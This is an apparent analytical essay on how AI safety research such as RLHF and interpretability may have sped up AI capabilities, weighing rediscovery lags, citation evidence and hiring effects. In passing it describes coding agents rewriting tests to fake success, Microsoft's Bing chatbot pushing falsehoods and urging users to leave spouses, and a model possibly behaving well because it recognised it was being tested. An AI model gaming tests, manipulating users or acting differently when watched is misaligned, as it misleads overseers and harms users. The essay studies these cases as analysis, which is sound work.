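In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a family of models made from GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the training made little difference on many standard tests of language ability.

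Davidson and colleagues calculated the compute-equivalent gain on several measures. Judged by raters' preferences, supervised fine-tuning improved GPT-3 more than making it 30 times larger would have, and RLHF then improved it more than a further 130-fold increase would have, for a combined gain of over 3,900. The gain was over 130 on three benchmarks, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, but there was no gain on many others.

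If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, a 3,900-fold gain equals almost eight years of progress, a 130-fold gain equals nearly five years, and no gain equals none. All three estimates are for the same training, so at most one can be the amount by which it advanced AI.

The eight-year figure is certainly too high. OpenAI had trained the models to please raters, so a test of how much they pleased raters was bound to favor them. The compute-equivalent gain is also enormous whenever extra compute barely helps with a task. Making GPT-3 larger did little to make it follow instructions, so even a modest improvement in following instructions looked like an immense increase in compute.

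An estimate of zero is probably too low if the milestone is fully automating AI research, which needs models that follow instructions. The most relevant measure would be how much the training improved performance on research tasks, which these benchmarks did not test. The comparison should also separate RLHF from supervised fine-tuning, since a lab without RLHF could still have fine-tuned its models on good examples.

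### Teaching coding agents not to cheat

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, raise a similar difficulty in 2026. An agent told to fix a bug may instead rewrite the test that detects it. Training it not to do so is safety work, because a system that fakes success on small tasks might do so on dangerous ones, but any paying customer would also want an agent trained this way.

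Suppose an agent attempts 100 programming tasks and the automatic tests accept 60 of its solutions, 15 of which are cheats. After a safety team retrains it, the tests accept 54, of which 2 are cheats. The agent's benchmark score falls from 60 to 54, but the number of tasks it actually solves rises from 45 to 52. The compute-equivalent gain is below 1 when measured by benchmark score and above 1 when measured by tasks actually solved.

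The team could give the old agent the same tasks with the tests locked, so that it couldn't tamper with them. If it now solved 52, it had the ability all along and the training only changed how it behaved. If it still solved 45, the training had probably taught it something about programming.

In both cases, a lab that uses the agent for its own research gets seven more working programs and wastes less time on fakes. That could bring the automation of AI research closer even if the agent's underlying capability hasn't changed. A team that followed Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice but measured capability by the ordinary benchmark score would report that its work had made the agent safer and less capable.

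## Judging when others would have made the same advance

How much a safety team's technique speeds up AI depends on the rediscovery lag, the time others would have taken to make the same advance. Nobody can observe this lag. Once OpenAI published its work on RLHF, every other lab could read it, so none of them could show how long they would have taken to develop the method on their own.

Researchers have to use indirect evidence. They can ask whether anyone reached the same idea independently, whether a rival technique would have worked, and who was working on what at the time. Occasionally a company releases a product without the technique, which provides an accidental comparison. The argument over RLHF and ChatGPT draws on all of these.

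### How RLHF reached ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. For the resulting paper, Christiano worked with Jan Leike and others at DeepMind to train simulated robots and game-playing programs using people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

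Christiano also wanted to try the method on language models. Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model, helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, but the results weren't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about that time and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. The team improved the method until it seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe led the effort that produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike, who had joined OpenAI by then, took over the team.

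ChatGPT came from a different group. According to Manke, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed it. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that his team had earlier built a system that answered questions by browsing the web, and that a conversational version was the obvious next step. They built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022, and worked on it for most of that year.

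OpenAI released ChatGPT quietly on 30 November 2022. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano thinks RLHF was bound to happen and mattered less to ChatGPT than people assume. He argues that imitation learning (here, supervised fine-tuning) works nearly as well. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He expected people to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thinks Schulman's team, which specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models because of GPT-3, would have built "this or something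 else equally good" without Christiano's work.

Oliver Habryka, the critic who estimated that ChatGPT added $10 billion to AI investment, runs the forum LessWrong. He disagreed in the discussion of Christiano's essay. He pointed out that in the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capability-focused lab had set up RLHF except Anthropic, whose staff included many former OpenAI employees. Habryka put the gap at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He also thought that RLHF gave developers finer control over a chatbot, especially over the kind of offensive or controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail.

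Habryka didn't accept Schulman's team as an independent source of the idea, because he believed Schulman was also motivated by safety. He thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial success. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Schulman's later career doesn't settle the matter. Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post-Training* lists him as a researcher at Anthropic, which might suggest a concern for safety, but Anthropic also sells chatbots. In his interview with Patel, he says he changed direction after GPT-3, which matches Christiano's account, but he doesn't say whether he would have refused to work on RLHF if someone had warned him about its side effects.

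Patel also asked Schulman whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Schulman said that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have made something "decently close", but that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. They would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and trained it on the results, which he said "looks a bit more like RL". So a substitute for RLHF existed, but it was harder to build than the term "imitation learning" implies.

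Work at other labs is evidence for both sides. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, so Habryka was wrong that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI. But Irving was a senior author of the Sparrow paper, so it also fails Habryka's test of independence. Google's chatbot LaMDA is better evidence for Christiano, because Google had fine-tuned it on rated conversations without reinforcement learning by early 2022, though Schulman thought it was more suited to playing characters than to practical work.

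The best evidence of parallel work comes from a university group. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, by Florian Böhm and colleagues, was published in September 2019, about two weeks before OpenAI's first RLHF results on language models, and used essentially the same method to train a model to write summaries. This suggests that once the basic idea was public, others could apply it to language without OpenAI's help. It doesn't show that the idea would have appeared without Christiano, because Böhm's paper came two years after the one by OpenAI and DeepMind.

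Both sides think others would eventually have developed RLHF. Christiano claims that his team did it before it was commercially important, and that others would have done it once it was. On this view, RLHF could have arrived several years after his team's first experiments and still delayed useful products by only a few months, because weak language models gained little from it.

An estimate should assume the same lag for the benefits of RLHF as for the harms. Habryka complained that people defending RLHF research had told him both that it would happen anyway and that their own work on it made a real difference. Both claims can be true if their work made RLHF arrive sooner, but then the safety benefits also come mostly from having it sooner. Christiano acknowledges this problem. He had hoped that early RLHF would let researchers start on more advanced methods, but most of these didn't work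 well until models were much larger, so the researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

### Comparing two OpenAI models

One way to test whether RLHF mattered is to compare two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022, text-davinci-002, which it trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 but a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another found conversations with 002 unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was much better from the day it came out.

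The difference between 002 and 003 can't show what a lab would have achieved without any research on human feedback, because 002 also depended on human ratings. OpenAI trained 002 to imitate the model outputs that reviewers had rated highest, which one commenter considered a form of reinforcement learning. Some of those outputs may have come from earlier models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. At most, the difference shows what the full RLHF method added to a simpler use of the same ratings, and even that is uncertain because OpenAI may have made other improvements to 003.

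Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. Another commenter guessed that RLHF does only a little more than supervised fine-tuning to produce good answers, but much more to prevent bad ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot might care most about preventing bad answers.

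Developers had been able to use 002 for months without anything like the excitement over ChatGPT, as one would expect if either RLHF or the chat interface was essential. The public's response to an RLHF model without a chat interface could have helped show which one mattered. OpenAI released such a model, 003, but only days before ChatGPT, which left too little time to observe the response to 003 on its own.

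Even "the chat interface" combines two changes, because designing the model for conversation improved its training as well as its appearance. Schulman told Patel that the older task of completing text helpfully had confused both the model and the people labelling its training data, whereas people already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Some of the improvement users noticed in ChatGPT could have come from the better training, and a lab using only supervised fine-tuning could have achieved it too.

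### Microsoft's accidental experiment

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, codenamed Sydney, sometimes insisted that false information was true or tried to persuade users to leave their spouses (Fortune, 2023). In the discussion of *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Gwern suggested that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4 on sample conversations, without RLHF.

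Habryka saw this as the missing comparison. If Gwern was right, Microsoft had used the next best technique for a few months. Habryka considered the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly. For instance, it often repeated itself, which neither 002 nor LaMDA did, although their developers had not used RLHF either. Habryka agreed that poor data might explain the failure but was sceptical, and offered to bet on what would happen if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training.

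Bing also used a newer and more powerful model than ChatGPT and, unlike ChatGPT, could search the web, so its input could include articles about its own outbursts or text that users had planted for it to find. The haste that followed ChatGPT's success doesn't fully explain the outbursts either. According to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, the company had been testing Sydney in India since late 2021, and users there were already complaining in November 2022 that it was rude.

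Later disclosures settled which model Microsoft had used, but not how the model had been trained. In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4. Gwern took this as confirmation of the whole theory, but an early version of GPT-4 could have had some RLHF or none. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training, which fits Gwern's theory without proving it. Microsoft staff have also said that hundreds of workers compared pairs of answers from the company's version of GPT-4, which is RLHF, but it isn't clear whether this happened before or after the launch.

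Gary Marcus raised another possibility in a column that Communications of the ACM republished. Microsoft may have tried to apply its existing RLHF to a newer model and found that it didn't work. Schulman's account makes this more plausible. OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used all the methods it had developed for its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning, and they still sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs".

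Even if Microsoft did skip RLHF, its Bing chatbot would show only how a rushed substitute performed. To judge what RLHF added, we need to know how good a substitute a competent lab would have built in a year without knowing about RLHF. Bing is some evidence that building a good substitute would have been difficult, but it doesn't show that it would have taken years.

### Do researchers quickly find what is valuable?

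Christiano's position rests on the argument that if a technique is valuable, people who want to make money or advance AI will soon develop it. Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replies that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard. It argues that few researchers were working at the cutting edge of machine learning, and that they were under little commercial pressure before ChatGPT.

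Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets better answers from a language model by having it write out its reasoning first. A small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the trick early on, and Conjecture says it took a few years to become widely known. Labs then began training models to reason this way. If the players found it using GPT-3, which came out in mid-2020, the delay was about a year and a half, since Google researchers published a well-known paper on the technique in January 2022. That is shorter than Conjecture suggests, but still a long time for such an easy and useful trick to go largely unnoticed.

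OpenAI's betting pool also supports Conjecture's argument. If the company's own staff had no idea how popular ChatGPT would be, other companies could hardly have been racing to build it. Schulman has also said that, "with full hindsight", a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. If so, a major advance was technically possible for three or four years before anyone made it.

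But Conjecture's argument depends on commercial pressure being low, and ChatGPT raised it. Companies now know that a better chatbot or coding agent can earn billions of dollars, so they have a much stronger reason to look for improvements. The rediscovery lag for a safety team's technique in 2026 is therefore probably shorter than it was for RLHF in 2019, at least if the technique makes products better.

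The evidence is consistent with useful chatbots arriving anywhere from a few months to perhaps two years later without the early work on RLHF. If having RLHF early made the whole field 2 percent faster until others would have caught up, a three-month lead would bring a milestone forward by about 1.8 days and a two-year lead by about 14.6 days.

### When credit adds up to more than the whole

Christiano had another objection to attributing a large effect to ChatGPT. AI investment also depended on the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the success of transformers and much else. Christiano argued that if each of these gets as much credit as Habryka gave to ChatGPT, the total will far exceed the variation in investment to be explained.

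A commenter replied that several causes can each get credit for the same result without anyone making a mistake, because each may have been necessary, as when a discovery needs two researchers. Google might not have invested if OpenAI had not demonstrated RLHF, or if Google had had different leaders. Both the demonstration and the leaders would then get credit for the same investment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT attracted 100 units of investment, and that it needed a strong language model, training for conversation and a free interface. Without any one of these, it would have attracted only 10. Each ingredient then made a difference of 90, and the three differences add up to 270. But RLHF was only one way to train a model for conversation. If ChatGPT would still have attracted 80 units with a supervised substitute, RLHF itself made a difference of only 20. The estimate therefore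 depends on whether RLHF is compared with no conversational training or with the next best method, and much of the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka is about how good that method was.

Christiano also corrected his own argument in Habryka's favour. When independent causes push investment up or down, their variances add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't have to add up to anything in particular. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the swings. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, its variance is 100² = 10,000, in squared billions. A cause with a typical effect of $10 billion has a variance of only 10² = 100, so there is room for

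10,000 / 100 = 100

such causes. Their individual effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the typical swing in the total, because some push up while others push down. Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the maths slightly wrongly.

The correction makes many moderate effects more plausible, but not many very large ones. A cause with a typical effect of $50 billion uses up 2,500 of the 10,000, so there can be at most four such causes. The calculation also assumes that the causes are independent, and in AI they often aren't. Microsoft's willingness to invest, for example, depended partly on what OpenAI had built.

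### Measuring counterfactuals in other sciences

Christiano described a lasting disagreement with Habryka about what drives technology. Christiano thinks it is mostly fundamentals, while Habryka thinks more depends on chance and particular people. Historians, sociologists and economists have studied this question in other fields, where there are far more cases.

The oldest method is to count discoveries that several people made independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus and the telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had three or more. These lists show that rediscovery is common, but they can't be used to calculate its rate because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. They can also miss discoveries that someone else would have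 made later, since researchers often drop a project when another person publishes first.

In *Scooped!*, a study of structural biology, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a way to observe the losers of such races. Biologists who work out a protein's structure deposit it in a shared database, which dates the deposit and normally keeps the structure confidential until they publish. If two teams deposit the same structure before either has published, they were clearly working on it independently. Hill and Stein found that the losing team's paper received about 20 percent fewer citations. The deposit dates are more useful than the citations for estimating the rediscovery lag, because they indicate roughly how long the world would have waited for the structure without the winning team.

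Another approach is to study what happens when a leading scientist dies unexpectedly. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, did this for 112 eminent scientists. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin then compared the fields of 452 life scientists who died prematurely with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published about 8 percent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who was still alive.

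These results give some support to both sides. The lasting drop in the collaborators' output suggests that particular people matter, as Habryka believes. The newcomers' contributions suggest that a field can make up for the loss of even a leading figure, though often with different ideas. An AI field without Christiano might likewise have worked on a different way of making chatbots behave. But the studies measure how much people published, and a field can publish as many papers while making a particular discovery years later than it otherwise would have.

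Their numbers also apply poorly to frontier AI. Hundreds of research groups can work on a protein or a disease, but in 2022 only a few companies had language models as good as GPT-3.5, so few could have found out how well RLHF worked on a model that capable. Those companies also hire each other's staff, as Irving's move to DeepMind shows, so two labs with the same technique may have got it from the same person. And there are too few of these labs for a statistical comparison between those that lost their safety teams and similar ones that kept them.

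Secrecy may be the biggest obstacle. Biologists' database entries eventually become public, but there is no equivalent public record of AI companies' unpublished research. If a rival had already secretly developed a safety team's technique, the rival gained nothing when the team published it, but outsiders would still credit the team with the advance.

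## Tracing how safety ideas spread into capability work

A safety team can speed up AI progress without inventing anything a lab would put in a product, because capability researchers may build on its findings. When other labs adopted RLHF, people noticed, because it was a finished technique with a name. A finding that gives someone an idea is much harder to trace.

Most of the worry concerns interpretability, since engineers find it easier to improve a machine they understand. Interpretability has also produced the best-documented case.

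### What Hungry Hungry Hippos borrowed

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how transformers copy patterns from the text they are given. If a document mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, components called induction heads locate the first "Ada" and copy the word that followed it. Olsson's team argued that this kind of copying accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. They thought this ability mattered for safety because it makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to anticipate.

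Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the finding to design a state space model to rival the transformer (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). A transformer relies on attention, which compares each word or word fragment (a "token") with the others in the text, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text so far, so their computation grows almost in proportion to its length, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at language.

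To find out why, Fu and Dao's team gave small models two toy tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears early in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must recall the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must answer "2" when it reaches "a" again. Existing state space models did badly, so the team designed a new layer, H3, to handle these tasks. One part of the layer holds recent tokens, and another stores selected information for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies their outputs with other signals from the input, which lets it check whether the current token matches an earlier one.

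The table shows how the designs did on the toy tasks and on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
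| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | already uses attention |

Olsson's interpretability work mainly gave the team a reason to think that copying and recall were the abilities that mattered. The multiplications came from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation that attention requires, and the recall task came from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks.

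The best-known results show little about how much the diagnosis helped. The hybrid of H3 and attention beat the transformer by 1.0 points of perplexity, but Gated State Spaces, which had failed the copying task, did almost as well once it also had two attention layers. Those layers probably supplied the missing ability by themselves. The hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a transformer, but that speed came from the running summary that all state space models have. The diagnosis seems to have helped most in the version without attention, which beat earlier state space models by 3 to 3.9 points but still trailed the transformer by 0.4.

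### What became of the architecture

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) brought the H3 architecture to safety researchers' attention. The essay predicted that H3 and its successor, Hyena, would probably not shorten AI timelines much, but took them as proof that understanding systems better can also make them more capable. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, replied that he knew of no real capability advance from such work, "especially not any that have persisted with scaling".

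That summary was fair in September 2023 but now needs qualifying. In December 2023, Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, a state space model that adapted H3's design. Its main new idea was to make what the model retains depend on the input, and Gu and Dao used the induction head task to explain why this was necessary. Several companies have since released language models that combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers, including AI21's Jamba in 2024 and IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 in 2025. Their main attraction is that they process long texts efficiently.

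This line of research has survived and reached commercial scale, but it has not replaced the transformer. Outsiders can't tell whether it contributed to the most capable models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the designs of those models secret.

Olsson's paper probably had little effect on the pace of AI. Researchers already knew that state space models were poor at language, and the recall task was six years old, so someone would probably have made the same diagnosis fairly soon. Suppose the paper brought this line of models forward by six months, and having them early made the whole field half a percent faster during that time. A later milestone would then arrive about 0.9 days sooner.

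### What citations record and what they miss

The H3 case is unusually easy to trace because academics published the method in full, with references. Counting citations still would not have revealed that the team borrowed a diagnosis rather than a design. Hyena's developers thanked three groups for "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", which doesn't show how much that research contributed to Hyena.

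Asking researchers what influenced them is better. Before writing *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Chan and Marius Hobbhahn confirmed with the researchers behind two capability papers that the work on induction heads had been a core motivation. But people can be generous or mistaken about where their ideas came from, and they may not know what they would have done otherwise.

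Large citation studies have mostly addressed other questions. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) come closest to a usable method in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*. They started with 174,705 papers, compared the abstracts with keywords for topics such as fairness and explainability, and kept the closest 1 percent, or 1,747 papers. They then looked for these papers in US patents and public code. Only a small subset appeared there, after about a year for code and up to eight years for patents.

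One could look for citations to lab safety teams' papers in research that made models more capable. Patent citations would be too slow, since some of a 2026 paper's influence might not show up in them until 2034. Sorting papers into safety and capability research would also be difficult. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped 6,442 conference papers and found that research on AI safety and research on AI ethics formed two largely separate clusters. Safety and capability research may not separate as clearly, because a paper on RLHF belongs to both.

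Citations also leave out secret work, and many AI companies publish little or nothing. Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reported on a study by John Ioannidis, who researches scientific practice at Stanford. His team looked for papers led by staff at 317 AI companies that had each been valued at over $1 billion, and found none for more than half of the companies. OpenAI accounted for almost 40 percent of all the citations, yet only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers.

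The study understates what safety teams make public because it left out blog posts and technical reports, where labs publish much of their safety research. An outsider can therefore often see that a safety idea was published but not whether a lab used it, and a low number of citations from capability papers is weak evidence that little has spread.

Ideas also spread through teaching and conversation. In the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one commenter said that several deep learning researchers had named the essayist Gwern as an influence, and that many university courses use the interpretability articles of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Another commenter doubted that these articles made anyone a better engineer, and thought they were popular because they were interesting and well presented. The two discussed a bet on whether good engineers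 would put any of Olah's work among the ten most useful things to read.

### How ideas spread inside a lab

Safety researchers at a lab share an employer with the people best placed to use their findings. In one discussion, a participant guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help with capability work. Another expected the team to have almost complete freedom, with the company influencing it mainly through hiring and culture. The first then said the pressure was mostly social, since people want to do work that excites their colleagues. Neither offered inside evidence, and even a team with complete freedom could give its colleagues useful ideas in casual conversation.

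In 2023, interpretability was mostly a research project, but labs now use it on commercial models. For example, Anthropic's researchers used it to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the company increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training and deployment, and to find its root causes.

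Interpretability work could improve products without leading to any new ideas for architectures. Suppose interpretability researchers trace a coding agent's cheating to a batch of faulty training examples, and engineers remove the batch. The next agent is safer and more useful, but no paper cites the work that improved it. Hobbhahn and Chan described this route in 2023, when they expected that a tool for checking whether a model had learned a particular concept would let developers iterate on the model faster.

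Commercial interest in interpretability is growing too. In late 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or working with the interpretability start-up Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in one of Goodfire's researchers. The talks are evidence of demand for this research, but they don't show that it has improved capabilities, because OpenAI could want it for safety, better products or both.

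Resemblance between two methods is also weak evidence that one came from the other. In 2025, press reports suggested that OpenAI had improved its models' reasoning by having another model research and grade their answers. A year earlier, OpenAI safety researchers had published a method in which a small model checked a larger model's maths solutions, partly to make the solutions easier for people to follow. The engineers may have built on that work or independently thought of using one model to grade another.

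### The argument over publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there was no general answer to whether interpretability researchers should publish. Publishing brings in newcomers, exposes mistakes and lets scattered groups build on each other's work. But a wide audience in machine learning consists mostly of people trying to make models more capable, and nobody can take an idea back once it is online. They recommended showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They thought methods for detecting what a model knows were fairly safe to publish, and that fundamental insights were riskier because they could change how developers design or train models.

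Nate Soares of MIRI argued for more caution in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He didn't think interpretability was close to insights that would significantly advance capabilities, and he accepted that secrecy would hinder the field's growth. But he expected that researchers would find serious capability improvements before they understood AI well enough to make it safe, and that they would need to start working privately before they found them. He wanted a network of researchers across organisations who shared findings freely within it and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct capability research.

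Defenders of open publication replied that transparency research had produced almost no capability gains. Hobbhahn and Chan cautioned against relying on this record because interpretability may have been too far behind the state of the art to be useful for anything. Lucius, a contributor to their essay, thought safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that was about as good as GPT-2. He expected anyone who understood them that well to be able to build far more capable systems. If he is right, the lack of capability gains up to 2023 doesn't show that successful interpretability would be harmless.

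A commenter on the H3 case study argued that interpretability had led to as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities, and to far fewer attempts at them. The commenter knew of only one new alignment method, which steers a model by adding to its internal activity, though others suggested a few more. The commenter recommended studying models' values specifically, because general exploration mostly turns up things that help capability researchers.

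Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, pointed out that many methods that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, which would make those methods safer to publish. Nanda thought that choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it, and that newcomers worried far too much about accidentally advancing capabilities.

Spillover may increase in future. A commenter on Soares's essay had believed that most advances came from scaling and from tinkering with designs to see what worked. But tinkering gets more expensive as models grow, which might lead capability researchers to look to interpretability for ideas.

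### The price of secrecy

Secrecy slows both kinds of research, so the decision depends on the ratio between the two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that published interpretability research makes safety research 30 percent faster and capability research 0.5 percent faster, because safety researchers are its main readers. If everyone withheld such research for a year, safety research would lose

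0.3 × 365 ≈ 110 days

of progress, and a capability milestone would arrive

0.005 × 365 ≈ 1.8 days

later. Each day of delay would cost about 60 days of safety progress. Even a halt advocate might consider that a bad bargain, unless they thought the safety research was almost worthless.

Sharing findings privately would lose less safety progress than withholding them entirely. If a trusted network preserved four-fifths of the benefit to safety researchers, the loss would fall to 22 days of safety progress, or about 12 days for each day of delay. That ratio also depends heavily on the 0.5 percent figure. If the figure were 10 percent, as one commenter guessed for publication norms in general, withholding everything would lose only 3 days of safety progress for each day of delay.

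One commenter replying to Soares suggested that secrecy does more harm than people assume. The commenter argued that interpretability is partly a matter of building good software, which improves only when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The commenter would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years because of publication, if that meant having good tools for looking inside models by then.

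These averages can mislead because a few findings probably account for most of the effect. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that someone who publishes five minor results without harm should not conclude that a major one will be harmless too. Suppose a fundamental discovery would advance safety research by 30 days but bring a capability milestone forward by 60. Withholding it would lose only half a day of safety progress for each day it delayed the milestone, even if publishing the previous hundred papers was right. Such a discovery is hard to recognise in time. Lucius expected that researchers would often learn whether a finding was major or minor only years after publishing it.

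### Who has the evidence

The labs hold most of the records that could settle how much has spread. Their internal messages and code histories would show when engineers first discussed an idea and whether they had read a safety team's work on it. These records would also help estimate the rediscovery lag if they showed that the capability team was already working on the same idea. A lab could also run removal experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues on each idea that came from safety research.

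An outside auditor could do this confidentially and publish only a total for each lab. But Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside safety evaluators published because they were worried about trade secrets. An audit of where capability techniques came from would involve those secrets much more directly.

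A cheaper method would be to survey current and former lab engineers, asking them to name the last few changes that clearly improved a model and where each idea came from. Starting from the improvements, rather than asking whether safety research had been useful, would also show how many of them had nothing to do with safety research. Confidentiality agreements and imperfect memory would limit the answers.

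AI systems that do research make ideas even harder to trace. An agent's logs can show which papers it opened during a project, which is a better record than most people keep of their reading. But the model may also have learned from thousands of safety papers during pretraining. If it later suggests an idea from one of them, the logs may not show the source, and the engineer who accepts the suggestion may not know it.

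## Accounting for people who move between safety and capability work

A safety researcher who joins a capability team brings everything they know, including ideas they never wrote down. Once Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI had made RLHF good enough for products, some of its members began applying it to products. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that effort became a separate team. A count of OpenAI's safety researchers would have fallen slightly, but it wouldn't have shown that the product side had gained people who had helped develop RLHF.

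Headcounts also can't account for jobs that combine safety and capability work. One graduate of MATS, a research fellowship that trains people for careers in AI safety, described their current work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". When a lab replaces departing experienced staff with beginners, the headcount stays the same even though the team is weaker.

AI agents make the count even less informative. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Human attention was the limit on the agents' output. An engineer who changes teams therefore takes along the ability to direct several agents, which could matter more than the engineer's own programming.

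### The entries for one hire

To estimate how one hire affects the pace of AI progress, we need to know what the person adds, what they would have done otherwise, who would have taken the job instead, and whom they attract. In the table, an engineer takes a safety job at one lab and turns down a capability job at a rival. The numbers are invented, and they are in hours because one person rarely changes the date of a milestone by days.

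| Entry | Hours by which the milestone arrives earlier (+) or later (−) |
| --- | --- |
| Side effects of the engineer's safety work | +3 |
| Capability work the engineer would have done at the rival | −20 |
| Work of the person the rival hires instead | +17 |
| Side effects of the runner-up, who would have had the safety post | −2 |
| Side effects of what the runner-up does elsewhere | +1 |
| A one-in-ten chance of attracting another capability engineer | +2 |
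| Total | +1 |

The result depends mostly on whom the rival hires instead. The table assumes this person comes from outside AI. If they leave a similar capability job at a third lab, and that lab can't fill it, the field loses 17 hours of work and the milestone arrives 16 hours later instead of one hour earlier. The calculation has to follow the chain of vacancies until someone enters the field or a job stays empty.

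Labs can probably replace a beginner easily, because many people apply for a limited number of junior posts. Experienced researchers are scarcer, so a lab that loses one may not be able to replace them. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior posts make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring, so it is probably becoming less realistic to assume that labs replace everyone who leaves.

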